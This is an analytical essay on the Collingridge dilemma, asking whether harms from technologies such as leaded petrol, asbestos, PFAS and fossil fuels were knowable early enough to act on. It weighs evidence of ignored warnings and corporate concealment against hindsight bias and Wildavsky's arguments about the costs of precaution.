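# Were the Harms of New Technologies Knowable Early Enough to Act On?

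## The Collingridge dilemma and what counts as knowing early enough

The Collingridge dilemma is a claim about why societies so often fail to control the technologies they adopt. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology at the University of Aston in Britain, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that in a technology's early stages, when people can still steer it, they cannot know enough about the harm it will do to society "to warrant controlling its development", but that once the harm is plain to see, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy have repeated the passage ever since, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that few of them engage with the rest of his argument.

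A version of the dilemma now frames AI policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, evidence about their risks arrives slowly, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues see the problem of acting early slightly differently from Collingridge. He thought that early on nobody knows enough to justify control, whereas they worry that policymakers who act too soon will entrench measures that do not work.

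Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car. Croy (1996) retells the example in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing the car's design and use would have been easy, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Seventy years later, everyone could see these effects, but hardly anyone could change the car. Collingridge called the two sides of the dilemma the "prediction horn" and the "control horn". Plainer names are the information horn (early on, people cannot know the harms well enough to justify control) and the entrenchment horn (once they know, control has become expensive and slow).

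The illustration is weaker than it looks because leaded petrol did not exist in 1908. It became the main fuel in the United States in 1925. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that year that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. Whether anyone could foresee this harm early enough therefore depends on whether we count from the introduction of the car or of the additive. The additive seems the fairer starting point, since a government could have refused it and kept the car. A test of the information horn therefore needs a narrowly described technology and a named harm.

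### Two claims in one

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. The dilemma is the claim that the first condition fails early and the second fails late. But nothing forces the two failures to occur together, and Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. That leaves four combinations:

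- Nobody could have known early, and change later became hard. This is the dilemma as Collingridge stated it.
- Somebody could have known early, and change still became hard. Here the information horn is false and the entrenchment horn true, so the trouble lies in what people did with the information. Leaded petrol is an obvious candidate.
- Nobody could have known early, but change stayed cheap. A factory that learns late that its machine oil causes cancer can buy a different oil. Workers exposed in the meantime still suffer, but the mistake does not run on for decades.
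- Somebody could have known early, and change stayed cheap. There is no dilemma, and if the harm went on anyway it needs some other explanation.

Collingridge's own remedy was to aim for the third situation by choosing highly corrigible technologies, where people can find and correct mistaken decisions quickly and cheaply.

Both horns of the dilemma rest on an assumption about time, that knowledge of a technology rises with use while control over it falls. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt list this alongside the assumptions about knowledge and about the power of those who act, and consider all three open to question. Knowledge need not rise with use. Some hazards have a long latency, a delay between exposure and visible harm, so a technology can spread for decades while its users learn nothing new about it. Control also does not always fall as far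 as the dilemma suggests. Parson points out that history refutes the most extreme version, in which control is futile, since industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, though late and against resistance.

The word "warrant" also gives the information horn a threshold. Collingridge could grant that people know something early on, as long as they know too little to justify control. Croy's main objection concerns this threshold. He argues that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He compares the car in 1908 with the electric car in 1990. Nobody could have predicted all the electric car's effects, but anyone could have forecast them far better than those of the first cars, because so much about it was familiar. If Croy is right, the information horn is an empirical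 claim that may hold for some technologies and not for others.

### Three grades of knowing

"Knowable" covers three situations that are easily confused. A harm was discoverable if a test that people could afford at the time would have found it. It was known if somebody, such as a factory doctor or a company chemist, had found it. It was shared if the knowledge had reached people able to act on it, such as regulators, legislators or the firm's directors.

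*Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 study of past hazards, makes a similar distinction. It uses "institutional ignorance" for cases where the relevant information exists somewhere in society but decision-makers do not have it, and "societal ignorance" for cases where nobody has it. The petrol additive MTBE is an example of institutional ignorance. Its introduction was based on what specialists knew about engines, combustion and air pollution. Information about its persistence in groundwater, and the taste and smell it gives to water, was also available but was essentially disregarded in the appraisal. A company that hides its own test results also keeps existing information from decision-makers.

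The agency's account of BSE ("mad cow disease") gives a good example of a harm that was discoverable but not yet known. British officials identified the disease in cattle in 1986 and based their early position on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check that belief began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Throughout, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, although nobody was looking for that evidence.

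Discoverability is the hardest of the three grades to apply fairly, because anyone who already knows the answer can name the test that would have found it. A harm should count as discoverable only if somebody at the time had a reason to choose that test over the many others they could have run, and if the result would have settled something. Research does not always do so. The agency reports a fisheries case in which a Canadian model of how fish species interact became less predictable as scientists added more biological data.

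### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The grades concern who knew. The European Environment Agency's 2001 study *Late lessons from early warnings* sorts what they knew into three states in its concluding chapter, with dated examples. The examples mention mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

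| State | What people know | The agency's examples | Action that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm and its probability | Asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma, from 1965 | Prevention, such as eliminating exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | The harm but not its probability | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention, such as reducing exposure |
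| Ignorance | Neither, because nobody has thought of the harm | CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974; asbestos and mesothelioma before 1959 | Precaution, such as long-term monitoring and keeping alternatives in use |

Asbestos appears twice because the three states describe a technology together with one of its harms at one date. A substance can be a plain risk in one respect while people remain ignorant of a worse harm, so there is no single answer to whether people knew about asbestos.

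People who are ignorant of a harm can't give a specific warning about it, but they may still know something useful. The agency observes that enough was clear at the outset about the persistence of CFCs and some other synthetic chemicals to deduce that any problem would take many years to go away. That was a reason to monitor them, but it falls short of an early warning, which here means a reason, stated before change has become expensive, to expect a particular harm from a particular technology.

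Collingridge put early decisions about technology in the bottom row of the table because he held that decision-makers act under ignorance. He rejected methods that weigh each outcome by its probability, since nobody can list the outcomes. Croy answers that complete ignorance would give no reason to prefer any path, including the cautious and flexible ones that Collingridge recommends. Even deciding how much flexibility to build in, Croy argues, requires some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. The objection seems right, but it shows only that Collingridge needed some forecasting himself, not that forecasts are good enough in any given case.

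### Four dates

The agency asked the contributors to its study when the first credible scientific warning came and when regulators and others took the main actions, and it looked at the gap between the two. A long gap suggests that something went wrong, but it cannot show whether the warning deserved belief when it came, or whether there was still time to change course cheaply. Those questions call for two more dates. In order of their usual discussion, though not always of their occurrence, the four are:

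1. The first specific warning, when somebody gives a reason to expect this harm from this technology. General unease about novelty does not count.
2. Persuasive evidence, when the case is strong enough to convince experts who have no stake in the product and did not issue the warning.
3. Lock-in, when sunk capital, lost substitutes and dependent users have made change expensive.
4. Effective action, when a measure actually reduces the exposure or the harm. Setting up a committee does not count.

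The information horn holds for a case if even the first warning came after lock-in. If persuasive evidence came before lock-in, the horn fails, and late action has to be explained by money, politics or institutions. The difficult cases are those in which lock-in came after the first warning but before the persuasive evidence, so that an impartial expert could reasonably have doubted the warning while there was still time to act. Much of the disagreement about the history of technology concerns these cases.

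Lock-in is the hardest of the four to date. Economists and policy scholars use the term for much the same thing as Collingridge's entrenchment, and Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, applies it to institutions as well as to machines. An outsider can check for several signs of it. The first is market share. Asbestos, CFCs and the industrial chemicals called PCBs each came close to a global monopoly in their uses. The second is the loss of substitutes, when rival products leave the market or never reach it because the price of the dominant one doesn't include the damage it does. The third is capital sunk in plant and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on such infrastructure as marks of an inflexible technology. The fourth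 is dependent users, including other industries, since changing one technology may mean changing many that have grown up around it. Parson adds the political constituencies that form around a product and have an interest in keeping it.

These signs don't give an exact date, because they appear over years and at different speeds. The European Environment Agency notes that technologies can lock in quite early, sometimes through chance or a first mover's advantage rather than merit. A range of years is therefore more honest than a single date. If the verdict on a case depends on which year in that range is chosen, that verdict remains open.

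### Enough evidence for what?

Whether knowledge comes "early enough" also depends on the proposed action. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill made this point in a 1965 lecture on telling causes from associations, which the historian Rosner (2015) revisits. Hill said one might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy on "relatively slight evidence". The recent thalidomide disaster had shown how terrible the harm could be, even if the chance of it was small. On "fair evidence", one might replace a workplace oil that probably caused cancer with one that did not, because a mistake would do little injustice. The European Environment Agency likewise ties the level of proof to the size of the harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Under Sweden's 1973 chemical law, regulators needed only a scientific suspicion of risk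 to act, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond all reasonable doubt.

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *H* the loss from failing to act if it is, and *C* the loss from acting if it is not. Acting has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose *H* is 99 units. A partial limit for which *C* is 1 unit is then worth imposing if *p* is above 1 per cent, but a ban for which *C* is 99 units is worth imposing only if *p* is above 50 per cent. A study usually costs less than either, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the result.

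The arithmetic also connects the two horns of the dilemma, because *C* rises as a technology locks in, and the evidence needed for a ban rises with it. A warning that would have justified refusing a product in its first year may not justify withdrawing it in its twentieth, even if nobody has refuted the warning. Evidence has to accumulate faster than the cost of acting on it. Collingridge would have objected that nobody can estimate *p* under ignorance, and he would have been right about harms nobody had thought of. But once somebody has named a harm, even a rough range for *p* may be enough to distinguish the case for a study from the case for a ban.

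There are three views on how often people knew enough in time. The first, which draws heavily on the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, is that credible warnings usually existed and those in power ignored or discounted them. The second is that the warnings look clear only in hindsight, because people at the time heard them among many others and could not tell which would prove true. The third, close to Parson's, is that the answer depends on how the harm arises, so harm from a familiar poison in a new product is easier to foresee than a new kind of harm.

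## The view that warnings existed and were ignored

If someone usually saw the danger years before anyone acted, then the claim in Collingridge's dilemma that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early is false for most well-known hazards. Better forecasting alone would then have changed little.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from governments that had the same facts and acted differently. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials could read the same research on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and its possible link with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. The European Environment Agency reports that the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep scrapie-affected animals out of food for people and livestock, while the British agriculture ministry did not. Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were doing serious environmental damage,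 but Britain accepted the causal link only in 1985. Britain was emitting the sulphur and Scandinavia was suffering from it, so self-interest seems a more likely reason for the nine-year difference than ignorance, although governments can disagree in good faith about uncertain evidence.

### The European Environment Agency's case histories

The fullest statement of the view is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first has 14 case histories, on subjects that include benzene, PCBs, BSE and overfishing. The agency chose well-known hazards for which there was enough information to judge how governments had handled them. It asked specialists to write short histories, without pay, that answered four questions: when the first credible warning came, when the main actions or inactions occurred, what costs and benefits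 resulted, and what lessons could be drawn. For the second volume, the agency consulted members of its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health scientists, on topics. It gave contributors seven questions and sent the case studies to outside experts for review.

The gaps between warning and action were long. Researchers showed in 1897 that benzene was a powerful bone marrow poison, and people knew by the late 1930s that PCBs were harming workers, but regulators did little to restrict either until the 1960s and 1970s. The second volume covered nine health hazards, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and its editors concluded from them that there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action".

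The twelve lessons the editors drew from the first volume fit this conclusion less neatly than one might expect. They fall roughly into these groups, with the agency's numbering in brackets.

| What the lesson asks for | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Seeking knowledge of harms | Monitor over the long term and research early warnings (2); look for blind spots in the science (3); reduce obstacles between disciplines (4); check conditions in the real world (5); use lay and local knowledge (8) |
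| Seeking knowledge of benefits and alternatives | Scrutinise the claimed benefits (6); evaluate alternatives and promote adaptable technologies (7) |
| Using knowledge | Respond to ignorance as well as risk (1); take account of different groups' values (9); keep regulators independent (10); reduce institutional obstacles to action (11); act on reasonable grounds for concern (12) |

Seven of the twelve lessons are about seeking knowledge, and the European Environment Agency remarks that the lessons before the last generally advise people to "know more". This seems odd advice from editors who think that enough was usually known. Part of the explanation is that somebody often already had the missing knowledge. During the BSE crisis, British slaughterhouse workers knew that plants were flouting the rules for separating risky offal from meat, while senior advisers did not. Listening to workers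 and other disciplines spreads knowledge of harms that some people already recognise. Only the advice on monitoring, blind spots and real-world conditions is mainly about harms that nobody has yet found.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges in its conclusions that regulators' inaction had harmful consequences that "sometimes could not have been" foreseen. Examples include the harms from CFCs and from diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and which caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. The cancers came as a complete surprise. But trials in 1953 had already shown that DES did not reduce the risk of miscarriage in certain groups of mothers, so doctors could have avoided some of the cancers, without foreseeing them, by no longer prescribing it. Governments took another 20 to 30 years to ban the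 drug. Withdrawing a drug that does not work deprives patients of almost nothing, so even a faint suspicion of harm would have justified it.

### No evidence of harm

Knowledge can fail to influence a decision because people misread "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". The British government's reassurances about BSE are the agency's classic example. Besides the late research on transmission from cow to calf, experiments on whether scrapie could pass to cattle began only in 1996, ten years after officials had identified BSE, although scrapie was a favoured explanation of its origin. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but symptomless cattle were entering the food chain.

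Scientists who do look can fall into the same error if their study is small. By convention they report an effect only if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, or one in 100. The convention limits false alarms but does nothing to limit missed harms. Suppose a disease strikes 1 worker in 1,000 each year, a new solvent doubles the rate, and a factory doctor watches 500 exposed workers for a year. The doctor should expect one case, but there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the solvent were harmless, the chance of seeing none would be 61 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that the solvent was dangerous should therefore still put the probability at about 38 per cent after a year without a case. A regulator would be wrong to relax on hearing a manager's truthful report that the doctor had found no cases.

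### What companies knew in private

Firms can also withhold what they know or dispute what others have found. The second practice is usually called "manufactured doubt". People with a stake in a product pay to make a finding look less certain than it is. Tobacco companies supplied the model for this. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), two surgeons published an association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading American medical journal confirmed it in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies and John W. Hill, a public relations executive, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, because they could use it to amplify sceptics. The European Environment Agency's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes the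 industry's main motive as generating controversy about the health risks of its products.

Philip Morris also ran its own tests of sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of a cigarette, at a secret laboratory in Germany, according to *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats*. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* describes an internal experiment in which rats breathed either sidestream smoke or the mainstream smoke that smokers draw in. The mainstream group recovered by the next morning, while the sidestream groups still had breathing symptoms. The company's researchers concluded that they would have to triple the particles in mainstream smoke to produce similar reactions. A paid consultant discussed the findings in a letter to the company's chief scientist.

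Researchers know this because litigation put millions of pages of company documents into public archives. They have to be selective about which documents they read. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's position on nicotine, selected documents by relevance and novelty after its first keyword searches returned more than 40,000 results. This method can show that particular people in a firm held a view, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of their colleagues shared it. Researchers can also use the documents to check what companies chose to publish. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) compared internal papers with the company's peer-reviewed results on additives and concluded that the published research could not be taken at face value.

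The evidence about the oil company Exxon is more exact, because its scientists wrote down numbers that others could later check. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these (seven internal memos and five papers) contained a total of 16 projections of global temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from others.

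Supran and colleagues first compared each projection's warming per decade with the warming later recorded. Their second test allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions. For this they took the slope of temperature against radiative forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases in watts per square metre, and multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if it differed from the observations by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Counting each graph or table once, however many emissions scenarios it contained, raises the first figure to 10 out of 12, which is why the published range is 63 to 83 per cent. The Exxon projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models. On a "skill score", where 100 per cent is perfect and zero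 is no better than forecasting no change, the Exxon projections averaged 67 per cent and the academic and government ones 69.

In 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly that nobody understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although company scientists had been making climate predictions for over twenty years. Their estimates of when human-caused warming would become detectable centred on 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, announced in 1995 that it had been detected.

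Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against the company and others, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The result's meaning for the information horn is less clear. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming and scored worse than a forecast of no change. Nobody in 1982 could have been sure that the later ones would do so well. Exxon's scientists also knew about as much as academics did and published some of their work, so the company had no great secret. And by 1977 whole economies already ran on fossil fuels. Exxon's files are good evidence that its executives misled the public, but they also show that the knowledge came after lock-in, as Collingridge predicted.

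PFAS fit the view better. These are the long-lasting "forever chemicals" used in non-stick pans, fabric treatments and firefighting foam. For *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read all 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, in an archive of papers from the manufacturers DuPont and 3M. To find out when PFAS toxicity became public knowledge, they searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on it up to 2002. They found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980.

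DuPont's internal record of warnings starts in 1961, when its chief of toxicology reported that materials used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". An internal note of 1970 described C8, the compound now usually called PFOA, as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1978 a company doctor found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees who worked near Teflon as in a comparison group. DuPont had two laboratories retest the samples, used the more permissive of their definitions of "normal", and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. Around 1980 the company reviewed eight pregnancies among exposed workers and found that two had produced babies with eye or facial defects. Two cases in eight cannot prove a cause, but the company thought the danger real enough to move women away from the chemical.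 At the same time, it told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects from C8.

Gaber and colleagues estimate that the industry was at least 21 years ahead of published science, and forty years ahead on the 1970 finding. The forty-year figure seems too high, because outside researchers published animal studies showing liver damage and tumours during the 1980s. The archive is also small and came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, so it cannot show how often the companies buried results. But a single authentic memo is enough to show that somebody knew, and the 1961 report came about two years before Teflon-coated pans went on sale to American consumers. DuPont could still have held back the pans then without disrupting anyone's life, though a finding of enlarged rat livers was a reason for more research and hardly yet proof of harm to people.

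Gaber and colleagues coded the documents for six strategies that earlier studies had found in tobacco and other industries, and they found four. They saw little sign that the chemical makers had paid for favourable science, as tobacco companies did. The chemical makers mostly kept quiet, which Gaber and colleagues call "the production of silence". An independent review of the published evidence may be enough to counter manufactured doubt, but it cannot cover results that a company never published. Only a duty to disclose can reveal those, and a weak one may not be enough. American law already required chemical makers to report substantial risks. When the Environmental Protection Agency pursued DuPont for failing to do so, the company settled in 2005 for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million of environmental projects, less than 2 per cent of a year's revenue from C8. Historians and journalists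 have also accused makers of leaded petrol and asbestos of concealment, and more recently social media companies over their research on teenagers.

### Undone science

Sometimes there is no evidence to hide because nobody has done the study. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that would help the public or the people at risk but that nobody with money wants to fund. A firm has little reason to pay for evidence against its own product, and a public agency may not know there is anything to look for. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 review, calls it remarkable that the PFAS makers did so few in-depth studies after their early findings. Outsiders may have lacked the means to do such studies. Gaber and colleagues note that until at least 1990 researchers could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical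 through the body.

Industry can also influence what public money pays for. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* uses internal documents to examine a 1971 US government programme against tooth decay, which focused on reducing the harm that sugar does. In the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies on to the committee planning a less hazardous cigarette, assuming that they wanted one and had the expertise to make it. Such research may be sound, but a committee that includes a product's makers seems unlikely to spend much of its budget studying what would happen if people used less of it.

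Undone science is the hardest of these failures to prove, because nobody can know what the missing study would have found, and critics can always name another study that should have been funded. The charge is convincing when people at the time had asked for the research. In the late 1960s the Swann Committee, which advised the British government on antibiotics in farming, raised concerns about resistant bacteria and warned against letting "the cry for more research" delay its recommendations. The European Environment Agency reports that nobody followed up the concerns about resistance until the 1990s. The DuPont doctor's liver results were also a reason to investigate further.

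### Cases that ended badly

Critics can object that the agency's editors chose their cases because they ended badly. The editors say that the 2001 cases are all "false negatives", hazards that governments and others once regarded as harmless. A collection chosen this way will always make warnings look reliable. The second volume is slightly more varied, and PreventionWeb counted five stories in which a quick response helped when it announced the volume.

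Many of the authors had taken part in the disputes they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases, discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had spent years trying to reduce American workers' exposure to it. Other contributors to the first volume worked for Greenpeace, and one of its editors was a former director of Friends of the Earth. Their involvement matters most when they date the first "credible" warning, because credibility is a matter of judgement, and someone who spent a career trying to get a warning heard may well judge it credible from the start.

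The editors disclosed the authors' involvement and replied that they would only have approached people who had already studied the case extensively. The European Environment Agency says it wanted to include false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples, but did not take up the editors' offer to print the strongest half dozen. The second volume included a chapter on alleged false alarms. The invitation was fair, but the fact that nobody accepted it is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since the companies had no obligation to do the editors' research.

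How much the objection matters depends on which of two probabilities one wants to estimate. The first is the chance that a harmful technology had attracted an early warning. Studying only harmful technologies is a reasonable way to estimate this, although editors looking for instructive stories will tend to pick well-documented hazards. The second is the chance that a technology that attracts a warning will prove harmful. The agency's 2001 collection cannot be used to estimate this, because it leaves out warnings of harms that never appeared. A regulator facing a new warning needs the second probability, and so does anyone who wants to refute Collingridge, whose claim was about what would justify control.

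## The view that warnings look clear only in hindsight

When Rachel Carson warned about DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), many of her American readers remembered two other health alarms, one over cranberries treated with a weedkiller that might cause cancer and one over thalidomide. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later judged the cranberry alarm false and the thalidomide alarm true, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his 2004 book of the same name. Readers in 1962 had to guess whether Carson's warning was true or false.

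Sceptics about early warnings think that most decision-makers could not have known which warnings to act on. If they are right, Collingridge's claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on still holds, even where somebody warned of them.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff provided experimental support for this view. In *Hindsight bias* he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people blamed American leaders after the Japanese attack for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

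*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975, reports experiments in which students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students did not learn how the event had ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups were misled. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome and rated the relevance of each fact in the account.

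In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, telling students that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who were not told how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. False reports also raised the estimates: students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent among students who were not told the result.

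The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account says that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A historian who lists early warnings makes the same kind of judgement about relevance, already knowing the outcome.

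Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had said, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, when people believed something had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The people who dated the first warnings for the European Environment Agency's case histories may have made the same mistake.

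The experimental evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, one successful and two failed. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. Seda and colleagues reported a failed replication in 2025. Some of the shift may also be legitimate, as Fischhoff concedes, since a reader who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare.

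Even at full strength, the average effect of hindsight would make a warning that deserved 20 per cent confidence seem to deserve about 30 per cent, which is too small a change to make a weak warning look overwhelming. Hindsight also can't explain what people did before they knew the outcome. DuPont's managers, for example, moved women away from C8 around 1980 because of what they believed then.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

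Even an unbiased historian can go wrong by choosing cases that ended badly, as the European Environment Agency's 2001 report did. Hardly anyone looks for early warnings about products that proved harmless, so nobody notices how many such warnings there were or how convincing they sounded.

The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is an example of a warning that could have looked prophetic. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, recounts how a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* suggested a link between the vaccine and autism in 12 children. Health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. Large studies then found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Had the vaccine really caused autism, the *Lancet* paper would now look like a clear early warning, because doctors had published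 it in a leading medical journal and governments had not changed course.

Fischhoff's misled students made this kind of mistake. They read the same account as everyone else and found good reasons in it for an outcome that had never happened. A fair test of historical warnings would put experts in the position of his uninformed group. They would read a mixture of true and false warnings, with the outcomes removed and the products disguised, and say which they would have acted on. If they could not tell the true warnings from the false ones, the people who ignored the true ones would have a good excuse.

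### Precaution has victims too

The excuse is stronger if acting on false warnings does harm. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of his later career arguing that it does. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He argued that people make things safer by using them, finding the faults and correcting them, so a rule against error also prevents the learning that would reduce it.

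He then argued that people can imagine far more dangers than ever occur, and that guarding against all of them uses up money, skill and attention that society will need for the dangers nobody has imagined. Wildavsky called guarding against specific dangers in advance "anticipation" and the general capacity to cope with surprises "resilience". He wanted a balance between them, but thought governments had gone too far towards anticipation. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview by Phillips, he gave the example of AIDS. Nobody he knew of had foreseen it, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but a thriving biotechnology industry was a great asset once the disease appeared.

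His third argument is that wealth protects health. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1981) observed that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accident and disease, and that in Britain people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. In an Econlib encyclopedia article, he and Adam Wildavsky quote an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income would reduce the risks to a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, a rule that makes people poorer can cause deaths that will not be recorded as its effects.

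These figures do not show how many deaths any particular rule has caused, or whether it has caused any. Sewers, vaccination and factory inspection also spread during the century Wildavsky chose, and some of the gain in safety must have come from these rather than from higher incomes. He did accept prevention where people know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that is no worse than the disease. Keeping workers away from asbestos dust would have met most of these conditions by 1965. Trial and error also depends on errors showing up reasonably soon, so it works badly for hazards with a long latency. Collingridge shared Wildavsky's hope of making mistakes cheap to correct, but he sought to do this through the choice of technology rather than by relying on growing wealth.

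Japan's response to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a better-measured case. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effects of shutting down the country's other nuclear plants. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. In a brief on the same research, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these deaths with a projected 130 from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. If their results held for the whole country, the deaths from higher prices would probably exceed the radiation and evacuation deaths combined within four years.

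The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but leaves out the comparison with the accident. That comparison is also incomplete, because the fair alternative to the shutdown is a Japan with its reactors running, where the chance of a second accident was small but not zero. Still, the cold-weather deaths are the kind of harm that Wildavsky had in mind, and nobody would have found them by looking only at nuclear plants.

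A mistaken precaution can also kill people directly. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Hansen and Tickner explain that experts took this so seriously because new strains usually appeared at a low level late in one season and returned as an epidemic in the next, two theories of influenza cycles suggested that a major outbreak was due, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December. The feared epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what was known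 at the time, and people who ignored true warnings are defended on the same grounds.

### Forecasting the telephone

In his interview with Phillips, Wildavsky also said he had asked many people whether anyone had predicted anything important in his lifetime, such as computers, nuclear warfare or feminism, and had found no such predictions. This informal survey was a poor one, since H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

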